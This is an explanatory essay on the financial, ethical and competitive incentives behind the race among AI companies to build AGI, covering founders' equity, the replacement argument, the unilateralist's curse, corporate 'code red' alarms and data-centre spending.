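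OpenAI's employees together hold about 25% of its shares, according to WIRED, almost as much as the foundation's 27%. Their shares help with recruitment and give them a stake in the company's success, but they would also lose money by carrying out a decision to slow down. OpenAI's earlier capped-profit structure offered a remedy, at least on paper, by letting the board cancel all equity if safety required it. The company's side explained this in an October 2022 message about Musk's complaints. A board would find that power very hard to use, because using it would wipe out the savings of the staff the board needed to make the technology safe.

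The computer scientist Stuart Russell, an expert witness for Musk, testified that the potential value of AGI gives companies enormous financial incentives to build it first, and that a handful of these companies could come to control most of the world's economic activity. He said these incentives could make safety "a secondary consideration". Under cross-examination, he agreed that if Tesla was developing AGI, the same incentives would apply to Musk.

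Founders can also profit from the race by investing in suppliers. Brockman testified that he had invested in the chip maker Cerebras, the computing provider CoreWeave and the energy company Helion, all of which signed major partnerships with OpenAI. An investor in suppliers gains when AI companies buy more chips and electricity, no matter which AI company is leading.

### Researchers who could earn more elsewhere

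Money also decides where some researchers work. In January 2018, when OpenAI was still a non-profit, Brockman told Musk that "we lose people on comp [pay] currently, but pretty much only on comp". He was arguing for more funding, so he had a reason to stress the problem. Still, by his account, many people accepted less than competitors would have paid them, while some left for higher offers.

AI researchers often rank interesting work above salary in surveys and job polls, but these results can be misleading about competition between companies. Suppose 90 of a laboratory's 100 researchers would stay for the mission at half the pay, and the other 10 would leave for a better offer. If those 10 include the people who know how to train the largest models, the laboratory still has to match its rivals' offers, even though most of its staff value the mission more than money. To do that, it needs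 investors who expect growth.

The mission helps with recruitment. In the same email, Brockman called the "moral high ground" OpenAI's biggest tool, and said that to keep it the company should try its best to remain a non-profit and put more effort into safety. Musk had said a few months earlier, on a call about moving to a for-profit, that keeping the moral high ground was "absolutely vital". Neither remark proves that the mission was insincere, since someone who believes in a cause can also notice that it attracts good people.

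Brockman also saw the danger of the contest he was in. In the same email, he wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," and promised that OpenAI would not destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". A little over a year later, OpenAI created its for-profit arm, in which he received the stake that made him a billionaire.

Some people have turned down money they could have had. Altman has repeatedly said that he owns no equity in OpenAI. According to the company, Musk refused shares in its for-profit arm several times, and when it sent him the announcement in 2019, he asked only that the company say explicitly that he had no financial interest. These refusals count against the idea that everyone at the top is chasing a fortune, but someone already very rich gives up little by refusing more money and may gain trust. Neither refusal shows indifference to status or control, and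 Musk had demanded a majority of the shares when they would have given him control.

In their September letter, Sutskever and Brockman went further, telling Musk they would happily give up their equity and personal control and make themselves easy to fire if working with him required it. Musk ended the talks the same afternoon, so they never had to act on the offer.

Resignations are a better test for people who are not already rich, such as Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the industry. But how much they give up depends on their contract. Technology employees usually earn their shares in stages over several years, and typically lose only the unearned shares if they resign. A researcher who resigns in protest may therefore lose most of a fortune by leaving early, but very little after many years, when they may still own shares that gain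 value if the company speeds up.

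## The argument that someone will build it anyway

When a researcher resigns from an AI company in protest, the company can usually hire a replacement. Many people who build advanced AI reason similarly about the technology as a whole. They think that if they stopped, someone else would carry on with less care. This replacement argument has three premises: somebody is going to build advanced AI, it matters who does, and we would be more careful than the others. The conclusion is that we should build it.

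The argument appeals most to people who are afraid of AI. Fear would normally keep them away from the technology, but anyone who accepts the three premises has a reason to start a company soon.

### Three companies and their reasons

OpenAI began with a short version of the argument. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google already owned DeepMind. In the same email, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints from the court record, Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which some kind of non-profit would hold the technology for the world. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

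Altman was writing privately, but to a possible donor known to fear AI. He gave no reason why a new laboratory would be safer than Google's. A month later he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement", but the safety he described came mostly from spreading the technology among many people. He still wanted rules for a technology he thought was unstoppable, but in the same message he advised holding back a planned letter about regulation until the laboratory was under way.

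Musk's objection to DeepMind was mainly about power. In 2016 he wrote that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" (Transformer, *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*). His OpenAI co-founders shared this fear of a DeepMind "dictatorship" and later feared the same of Musk.

OpenAI began as an alternative to Google, and in 2021 a group of its former employees founded Anthropic as an alternative to companies such as OpenAI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), recalls facing the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He decided that the danger depended on how developers trained, tested and restrained their models, so a company that did these things well could leave the world with less risk than if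 it had never existed.

Amodei says Anthropic's plan was to influence other companies by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He denies that the plan was to finish safe AI before anyone else could finish the unsafe kind. He is a chief executive writing about his own company years after the event, but he admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

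Musk's reasons for founding xAI are harder to document. He founded the company three months after signing an open letter that called for a pause in large AI experiments, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online summary of academic work on the subject. The timing fits two explanations. He may have wanted everyone to stop and, when nobody did, preferred to be among the builders, or he may have wanted his competitors to wait while he caught up. Musk had also been an early investor in DeepMind, so he has put money into three of the companies competing to build AGI.

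### When one more company lowers the risk

A careful newcomer can still make the world less safe, because its arrival may cause everyone else to hurry. Suppose that the existing companies have a probability p0 of causing a catastrophe if one of them builds AGI first. The newcomer has a lower probability, p1, if it wins, and its chance of winning is q. Its entry adds d to the risk when a rival wins. Without the newcomer, the total risk is p0. With it, the total risk is

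q × p1 + (1 − q) × (p0 + d).

This is lower than p0 only if

q(p0 − p1) > (1 − q)d.

The left side is the benefit of the newcomer's extra care, multiplied by the chance that it wins and the care makes a difference. The right side is the harm done by the extra haste, multiplied by the chance that someone else wins.

Suppose, for illustration, that the existing companies carry a risk of 10%, while a newcomer carries a risk of 5% and has a 25% chance of winning. If its entry didn't affect its rivals, it would lower the overall risk by 1.25 percentage points, which is 25% of the 5-point difference. But a rival still wins 75% of the time, and the world then bears any risk added by the rivals' haste without the benefit of the newcomer's care. Entry therefore helps only if it raises the rivals' risk by less than about 1.7 points (1.25 divided by 0.75). A newcomer half as risky as its competitors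 would do net harm if it pushed their risk from 10% to 12%.

A newcomer with a 50% chance of winning could add up to 5 points to its rivals' risk and still do good, but with a 10% chance it could add only slightly more than half a point. This seems to favour ambitious newcomers, but a company improves its chances by quickly raising money and hiring scarce staff, which are the things most likely to alarm its rivals. It therefore can't easily increase q without also increasing d, a tension Amodei admits to.

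Nobody has measured d, but OpenAI's early history suggests what it might include. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's staff, and asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A few weeks later, a correspondent warned Musk that publishing OpenAI's research might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever conceded that if AI improved very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, openness would help an unscrupulous developer with a lot of hardware. He expected OpenAI to share less as it got closer to its goal, but for the time being he favoured sharing everything, at least "for recruitment purposes".

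OpenAI's largest effect on the world may come through the companies that its former members started. Without OpenAI there might have been no Anthropic and no xAI, so a full account of OpenAI's effect has to include theirs. No one could have estimated the effects of these companies when OpenAI was founded in 2015.

Amodei's defence amounts to saying that d can be negative. If a newcomer's example leads its rivals to adopt safeguards, and these reduce their risk by more than the added haste raises it, then entry helps even if the newcomer is no safer than they are and is unlikely to win. He also argues that carefully built AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse, which would also lower the risk when a rival wins. Both effects are possible, but his evidence that competitors copy good practices comes largely from his own experience of recruiting, and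 a competitor can copy a practice without becoming much safer.

### Would somebody else really build it?

The first premise, that somebody will eventually build AGI, is easy to confuse with the stronger claim that AGI will arrive at about the same time whether or not a particular company takes part. The replacement argument needs something close to the stronger claim. If a company's absence would delay AGI by five years, the world would have five more years to study safety and pass laws, and the company could no longer say that its work merely replaced someone else's.

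The weaker belief was common in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, where 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. An earlier report on the survey, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists "a sense of technological inevitability" among its findings. But the question included no definition of AGI and no date. A respondent could agree while expecting AGI in 2100, or while thinking that closing a single laboratory would set the field back by years.

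Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were much more likely to want the fastest possible development. They may have seen no point in delaying something that was coming anyway, or their enthusiasm for AGI may have made it easier to believe it was coming. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Very few respondents named existential risk or the control of AI as their main worry, but those who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to do so than those who rejected inevitability (5% versus 1%). Belief in inevitability can accompany both haste and fear, as it did in the founding of OpenAI.

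The AI Now Institute regards the claim that AGI is inevitable as rhetoric. In its view, the idea that another company will build AGI if one holds back gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" and keeps investment flowing. It cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76% thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The field has advanced very quickly since then, so the result may be out of date.

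AI Now is right that the belief is useful to the companies, but it can still be true. In 2026, several companies in more than one country are close to the frontier, so the work would probably continue if any one of them stopped. This was much less obvious in 2015, when Altman named a single rival in his email. Acting on the belief has helped make it true, since every company founded on it gives the next founder another competitor to worry about.

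People also tend to overestimate their rivals. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and at first he told no one. When war broke out he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off the British project. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) recount in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that he later concluded he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, which continued without him.

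In February 2016, Musk put the chance that DeepMind would build "a deep mind" within two or three years at probably more than 10%, and told his colleagues that it is far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. That may be good advice for a company that is already competing, but a person who follows it when deciding whether to enter will think the first premise is stronger than it is.

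### The weapons scientist's excuse

Philosophers discussed this argument long before AI companies used it. Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) describes an imaginary scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but correctly says that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover pointed out that a hired killer could offer the same excuse.

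He nevertheless found it hard to refute. Glover was defending consequentialism, the view that only the results of an act make it right or wrong. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the paper, explains that on this view an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong. Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), calls this an embarrassment for consequentialists, who can see that the results are bad when enough people act but seem unable to condemn any one person's act.

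Glover looked for differences the scientist had missed. If colleagues respect the scientist, taking the job makes weapons research more respectable. Refusing on principle makes the research slightly less respectable and leaves him free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. He might also do something useful with his time, which the other applicants might not. Such effects can grow through what Glover called spirals, as when falling confidence in a currency leads more people to sell it. A well-known safety researcher who joins a frontier developer may start a small spiral by making it easier for the next one to join.

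Some differences are real but too small to notice. Glover imagined a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. The next week, the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager could notice any one theft, yet the whole village goes hungry again. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total harm. Similarly, a new company that brings AGI forward by two weeks may seem to have changed nothing, but twenty-six such companies bring it forward by a year.

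These replies don't always defeat the excuse. Glover allowed that a scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospects might be justified in taking the job. He also rejected what he called the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist, which is roughly that evil may come into the world, but not through me. Glover thought that following it could mean avoiding personal wrongdoing while other people suffered as a result. A founder who believes the replacement argument can make the same complaint about critics who stay out of AI.

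But a founder's position differs from that of Glover's scientist, who fills a post that already exists. An engineer who accepts an offer from an established AI company does the same, and unless she is unusually good, the company would soon find someone similar if she declined. A founder creates new posts and raises money that might have gone into something else, so he can't use the engineer's excuse. He has to show that his company does good, which is a stronger claim than that it does no harm.

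### Why founders overrate their own care

That claim depends on the founder being right about his own company. Suppose three companies each put their own risk of catastrophe at 5% and each rival's at 10%. At least two of them must be wrong. In the earlier example, if the newcomer's true risk is 9%, not 5% as it believes, the most it can safely add to its rivals' risk falls from 1.7 points to a third of a point.

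Vanity could explain such errors, but honest people make them too. The paper by Bostrom and colleagues deals with situations in which any one member of a group can take a step that affects everybody. Let the true value of the step be V. Each of N people estimates it with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If V is negative, the chance that a given person wrongly goes ahead is

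p = 1 − F(−V),

where F(x) is the probability that the error is no greater than x. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

In one of their examples, V is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone makes the mistake about 16% of the time, but the chance that somebody makes it rises to about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. The harm occurs because the most optimistic person decides for everyone, a problem the three philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

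Many people could have started an AI laboratory in 2015 or 2021. Those who thought they would make matters worse mostly stayed out, so the founders are likely to be the people who were most optimistic about their own carefulness. This reasoning doesn't fit perfectly, because it assumes that starting a laboratory is equally good or bad whoever does it, while the founders argue that it matters who does. Still, founders have to estimate how much safer their company would be, and the people who overestimate this most are the most likely to go ahead.

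As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone. They can pool what they know, or hold a vote and accept the result. If they can't communicate, each can imagine being the most optimistic member of the group and ask whether the step still looks wise. In one version of the model, a person who is the only one able to act should go ahead on any positive estimate of the step's value, but one of four such people should wait until the estimate reaches one standard deviation. A large group of American microbiologists held back together in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its dangers. They kept to this until a conference the following February agreed on guidelines.

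The obvious objection is that mavericks have done a lot of good. Most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues would presumably have voted against leaking the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. The three philosophers reply that we may remember the successes of people who acted alone better than their failures, and that a wider electorate might have supported him. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, notes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else.

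A founder's better reply is that holding back works only if everyone does it. Bostrom and colleagues themselves consider five nations that could each alter the climate. Four agree to abide by a vote, while the fifth intends to go ahead whatever the result. If the four hold back, they leave the decision to the least cooperative member of the group. An AI company that withdraws out of modesty may likewise leave the field to less modest companies. This is a good reason to seek an agreement that binds everyone, but it doesn't show that any particular founder is as careful as he thinks.

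### The hope of a transformed world

The replacement argument could justify building something that one would rather nobody built. Many people in AI do want it built, because they expect it to make the world enormously better. One way to tell the two motives apart is to ask whether a person would gladly stop if everyone else did. Amodei calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". Only the infeasibility depends on other people, including some in authoritarian states that he doesn't want to see build AI first.

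He began his career as a biologist, hoping to find better treatments for major diseases, including some that had affected him and his family. He moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually be the most effective way to speed up that work. For someone with this hope, a year's delay means that people die of diseases AI might have cured, even if no rival is close. But a catastrophe would prevent those cures too. Moving faster is therefore justified only if the benefits of arriving sooner outweigh the safety that extra time would provide.

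In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres (2024) give a much less flattering account of such hopes. They argue that seven related ideologies drive the pursuit of AGI. The acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Adherents of the first four look forward to enhanced humans or superhuman machines that will remake life and perhaps the universe. Rationalism is a movement to improve human reasoning, effective altruism is a movement to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermism is the view that people who may live in the distant future deserve great weight.

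Gebru and Torres trace the ideologies that motivate AGI development to the eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and argue that its racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people survive in the movement to build AGI. They think talk of "safety" and benefiting humanity helps the builders escape accountability. In their view, researchers should give up on AGI and build systems for defined tasks, which they can test properly.

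Globaia sets out the part of Gebru and Torres's evidence that concerns money. Musk, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, whom the paper links to these ideologies, were early backers of DeepMind. Open Philanthropy, a funder associated with effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, $500 million of it from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, then a prominent effective altruist. Gebru and Torres argue that the ideologies' visions of paradise and doom both serve to justify building AGI. The hope of paradise is a reason to build it, and the replacement argument draws on the fear of doom to claim that only the right people can be trusted with the work.

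Others who do not accept the whole thesis have noticed the same pattern. AI Now argues that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. Gregory's *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence* gives an example from July 2017, when Musk urged a meeting of US governors to regulate AI less than a week after receiving Sutskever's email about locking down a hardware advantage. Someone who thinks AI is coming anyway can consistently want both strict rules and the best laboratory, so Musk was not necessarily being hypocritical. But the regulation he asked for did not come in time to make the laboratory unnecessary.

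In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan accepts that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions that outsiders find strange, such as the belief that AI will largely determine the future. But Brennan objects that Torres treats people who disagree as believers in a single creed. Torres and Gebru's bundle includes both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research because he thinks it will kill everyone, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay will cause deaths. Beliefs that both men hold can explain why they care so much about AI, but not why Andreessen wants to build it and Yudkowsky wants to stop.

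Longtermism is an especially poor explanation for rushing to build AGI. If the future could contain vastly more people than are alive today, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would justify a long wait. A longtermist has a reason to hurry only if waiting is dangerous, for example because, as the replacement argument claims, a less careful company would build AGI first.

The funding record is the best evidence for the thesis, though it is strongest for the early years, when a few rich enthusiasts could decide whether a laboratory existed. It shows less about why people work in AI. According to Globaia's own summary, many researchers have never heard of these ideologies, and only about 3% of O'Donovan's respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry. Most investors in frontier developers can now want their company to stay ahead of its rivals without having any view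 about the fate of humanity.

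## Fear of rival companies and its effect on pace

An AI company can fall behind without making a mistake if a competitor releases something better. Managers who fear this tend to declare an internal emergency, move staff and computing power to the threatened product, put off other work and try to launch their response sooner. That launch may lead the competitor to do the same. Memos, reassignments and launch dates provide evidence of these emergencies, and journalists have documented two of them well, Google's in December 2022 and OpenAI's in December 2025.

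### Two alarms

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Within weeks Google's management had declared a "code red", as Grant and Metz reported for the New York Times. Google's own researchers had developed the core technology behind ChatGPT, and the company had already built a chatbot, LaMDA, that could have rivalled ChatGPT. But chatbots mixed fact with fiction and sometimes produced hate speech, which could damage Google's brand. They were also a poor place for advertisements, which brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue.

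ChatGPT made it riskier for rival companies to wait. According to a memo and an audio recording that the newspaper obtained, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, redirected many groups to deal with the threat. Google reassigned people from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to build and release AI products, aiming for a conference expected in May. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reported that Google required every major service with more than a billion users to include generative AI, which produces text or images, within months.

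Other changes lasted longer. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) recounts that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin came back full time and reportedly urged staff to work longer hours, while Demis Hassabis took charge of the merged AI laboratory. By December 2023 Google had a model, Gemini, that matched ChatGPT on a series of tests. The alarm had made Google willing to release the technology it already had, and then to concentrate on improving it.

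Three years later the two companies had changed places. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and on 1 December Sam Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). He postponed advertising, shopping features and, to a lesser extent, AI agents. OpenAI planned to keep the code red in place for eight weeks. It released a new model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December and an image generator on 16 December, and intended to finish with another large update in late January.

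OpenAI was already working on GPT-5.2 before the alarm. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, told reporters that the company had been building the model for many months, and that the alarm had helped with the release but was not the reason for its timing. She had an obvious interest in denying that OpenAI had rushed, but Fortune (2025) also reported that outside customers had been testing the model for several weeks, so it existed before the memo. The alarm could have brought this launch forward by days or perhaps weeks. It may have sped up later models more, but outsiders don't know when OpenAI had originally meant to release them.

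OpenAI postponed its advertising and shopping plans, which were supposed to help it break even by 2030, to keep its main product competitive. This suggests that making money soon was not its main motive. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and colleagues that if Google overtook OpenAI in raw performance, that would basically kill OpenAI's business of selling developers access to its models. Altman reportedly thinks of new competitors as a pandemic that has to be fought before it spreads.

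Still, a memo meant to motivate 3,200 employees may exaggerate the danger. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and one employee described the mood as focused rather than panicked. OpenAI had also raised alarms before, over DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude.

An alarm about a rival mostly shifts a company's effort from one product to another. If engineers move from building agents to improving ChatGPT, work on ChatGPT speeds up and work on agents slows down. To speed up everything at once, a company needs more chips and data centres, and it has to order them years before it knows whether it will need them.

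### The risk of building too little

In July 2024, a Barclays analyst asked on Alphabet's second-quarter earnings call whether the industry might soon have built too many data centres (Alphabet, 2024). Pichai, who runs both Google and its parent company, Alphabet, replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He said that surplus infrastructure would have a long life and that Google could use it for other things.

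Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar argument on a podcast in September 2025. *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (Lazarus, 2025) quotes him as saying that misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of building too slowly was higher. He argued that if superintelligence became possible in three years and a company had planned for five, the company would be out of position for what he expected to be the most important technology in history.

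Some invented figures show how this reasoning works. Suppose that a company which builds data centres for an AI boom that never comes wastes $200 billion, while a company which fails to build for a boom that does come misses $1 trillion in profit. If p is the chance that the boom comes, building pays when

p × 1,000 > (1 − p) × 200,

which means when p is greater than one in six. The company should build even if it thinks the boom will probably not happen. More generally, if B is the waste from overbuilding and M the cost of missing out, building pays when p is greater than B / (B + M).

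The answer depends heavily on M, which nobody knows:

| Assumed cost of missing out | Building pays if the chance of a boom exceeds |
|---|---|
| $200 billion | 50% |
| $500 billion | 29% |
| $1 trillion | 17% |
| $5 trillion | 4% |
| $10 trillion | 2% |

An executive who expects AGI to take over much of the world's paid work will value the prize in the trillions of dollars, and can then justify building even if the chance of success is very small. Pichai's remark about other uses concerns the possible loss. If Google could recover half of the wasted $200 billion, the chance of success needed to justify building in the original example would fall from one in six to one in eleven.

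But the calculation assumes that a company that builds will get the prize. Suppose instead that four equally strong companies build and only one can win. Each then has a p/4 chance of gaining the trillion. The investment makes sense only if p/4 exceeds one in six, so p, the chance of a boom, now has to exceed two in three. All four may build anyway if each believes it is stronger than the others.

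Competition also affects how much they build. Suppose that the boom has come, that each of the four has spent $100 billion, and that a company's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Another $50 billion would raise one company's chance from 25% to 33%, which is worth about $83 billion to it, so it spends the money. The other three do the same for the same reason, and each company's chance returns to 25%. Together they have spent another $200 billion, which may make the technology arrive sooner.

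Overbuilding is also more dangerous for some companies than for others. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would survive if AI disappointed, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic depend on continuing to raise money. For a company that could go bankrupt, B includes the value of the whole company.

Pichai and Zuckerberg were both defending large spending plans, so they had reason to make underinvestment sound frightening. But their companies then spent the money. Alphabet's capital spending rose from $13 billion in the quarter Pichai was discussing to $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

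### What economists predict for leaders and laggards

Economists were modelling contests like this decades before ChatGPT. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) notes that competition speeds up innovation in some of the classic studies but weakens the incentive to innovate in others. The effect depends largely on whether a company is ahead of its rivals, level with them or behind.

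In Glenn Loury's 1979 model of a patent race, each company makes one investment, which sets its chance of success per year, and the first to succeed takes everything. Adding competitors makes each company invest less, because it is less likely to win, but the invention still tends to arrive sooner. For example, a single company with a success rate of 20% a year would expect to wait five years. If three others joined and each of the four invested only enough for a 10% rate, the first success would come after two and a half years on average. Loury also found that the companies together would spend more than was good for society, since much of what each gains comes at the others' expense.

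In 1980 Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed an assumption in the earlier model. Instead of committing money in advance, companies paid for research as they went along and stopped when one of them won. This changed part of the result, so that more competitors made each company spend more. AI developers pay in both ways, since they commit to data centres in advance and pay salaries every month.

In Loury's model, no company is ever ahead or behind. A company that has been searching for five years is no closer to success than one that started yesterday with the same investment, so both keep the same pace until the race ends. This may describe a search for a single unexpected idea better than it describes AI development, where companies build each system on what they learned from the last.

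Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole (1985) asked when companies adopt a technology that gets cheaper with time. Each would like to wait but fears pre-emption, meaning that a competitor will move first. Suppose December is the best month for two companies to launch a product, each month earlier costs a company $5 million, and the first to launch earns $50 million more than the second. If one plans to launch in December, the other can profit by launching in November, so the first considers October. They stop choosing earlier dates only when they reach February, because launching ten months early costs the full $50 million advantage.

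The leader in this model therefore moves much too early and ends up no better off than the laggard. Once the laggard has lost first place, it has no more reason to hurry and waits until launching is cheap. Google, by contrast, hurried most after it lost first place in 2022. It had good reason to, because AI companies compete in a series of launches, and a company that falls behind in one can still lead in the next.

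Kenneth Arrow's replacement effect, from a 1962 paper, better explains Google's behavior. A company that earns a lot from an old product gains less from a new one, because the new product replaces some of the old one's sales. Suppose a chatbot would earn $10 billion a year but take $6 billion from Google's search advertising. Google would gain only $4 billion, while a newcomer with no advertising revenue to lose would gain the full $10 billion. The leader in the old market therefore holds back, and the newcomer launches first. But once the newcomer's chatbot is taking the $6 billion, Google loses that money whether or not it launches its own, so it no longer has this reason to hold back.

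The fear of losing search revenue has not gone away. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that growth in Google's search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 12% in the third. Investors worried that AI was hurting the business, and Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its results missed expectations. But search revenue was still growing almost four years after ChatGPT appeared.

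Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2005) studied the patents of British companies and found that innovation rose as competition increased from a low level, then fell when competition became very strong (an inverted U). They argued that companies level with each other innovate to escape competition that reduces their profits. A company that is behind has less reason to innovate, because catching up would only let it compete on equal terms with a strong rival. A company with a comfortable lead has little need to extend it.

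By this account, fear should speed up Google, OpenAI and Anthropic most when they are close together, and companies further behind may give up. Microsoft and Amazon, whose chief executives say they are content to let others lead, partly fit. Siegler thinks their own efforts to build frontier models are less vigorous than their competitors', although neither has stopped trying. Meta fits the account badly. It slipped behind the leaders in 2025 and responded by offering researchers millions of dollars to join its new superintelligence laboratory. A company that is behind but has plenty of money and expects an enormous prize may not behave like the ones in the model.

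### How long a lead lasts

Leads in model quality have usually been short. GPT-5.2 tied with Gemini 3 Pro on an index of coding tests within weeks of Gemini's release, according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*. Two months later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a human programmer 12 hours, twice the figure for GPT-5.2, the previous leader (Understanding AI). By July 2026 analysts were asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, whether the company had given up the frontier. He conceded that Google was behind on coding, and its next Gemini model was late (The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race*).

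Competitors catch up quickly because they learn from each release what is possible. They can also hire people who worked on the model, or train their own on its answers, a method called distillation. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the best closed ones, so a leading company's products soon have cheaper substitutes.

Users switch products more slowly than benchmark rankings change. In November 2025, when Gemini 3 appeared, ChatGPT's website still had 5.8 billion visits, compared with 1.4 billion for Gemini's, although ChatGPT's number was falling. Business customers seem to be less loyal. The investment firm Menlo Ventures put Anthropic's share of the business market at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%. OpenAI disputes these figures and points out that Menlo has invested in Anthropic.

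Having many users may also help latecomers more than pioneers. Google has nine products with more than a billion users each, including Gmail and YouTube, and can offer Gemini to people who weren't looking for a chatbot. It gained those users by being early in email and video, not in AI. Conversations with users also help developers find and train away a model's failures, but every large company now has plenty of these conversations. Talented researchers like to work at the leading company, but they can leave when another takes the lead.

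Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces the next ones, could make a lead last much longer. Suppose the leader is three months of research ahead and its AI doubles the speed of its work, while the follower's weaker AI makes work only one and a half times as fast. After a year, the leader has done research that would have taken 24 months without AI, and the follower has done 18 months' worth. The gap has grown to nine months' work. If both had the same AI, the gap would stay at three months' work, which the follower could do in less than three months.

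Fear of rivals gives a leading company a reason not to sell its best research model. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including current and former employees of frontier developers. Twelve said companies might keep such models to themselves to avoid helping competitors. Ten mentioned that computing power is scarce, and one suggested that $100,000 of it might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries.

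But ten of the 25 also mentioned financial pressure to release. One, the founder of a startup, said that holding a model back is expensive when a laboratory has to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors that revenue is growing. Since 157 of the 182 researchers invited did not take part, the answers are mainly useful as a list of reasons. They show that fear of competitors can push a company to release a model early to keep its customers, or to hide the model and use it to speed up its own research. In the second case, outsiders would see fewer releases even as the race sped up.

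Short leads also keep companies racing. When a lead lasts only two months, the companies behind soon have another chance to win, and the leader risks being overtaken if it stops. If a lead lasted ten years, the others might give up and the leader could take its time.

### Spending and pace in 2025 and 2026

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. That implies about $114 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Three of the four raised their plans for 2026 during the year, and Microsoft's is well above the January estimate:

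| Company | Capital spending planned for 2026, in January | In October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | more than $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |

Not all of this spending is for AI, since Amazon's total includes spending outside its cloud division, but the companies are still sacrificing a lot of cash. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left over after investment, fell by 70% in a year to about $62 billion, and it was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

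Fear of competitors is only one explanation for the spending on data centres. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year, and Microsoft's finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply. Even a monopolist would build data centres with so many customers waiting. We can't tell from the spending figures how much of the construction is meant to meet demand and how much is meant to guard against falling behind.

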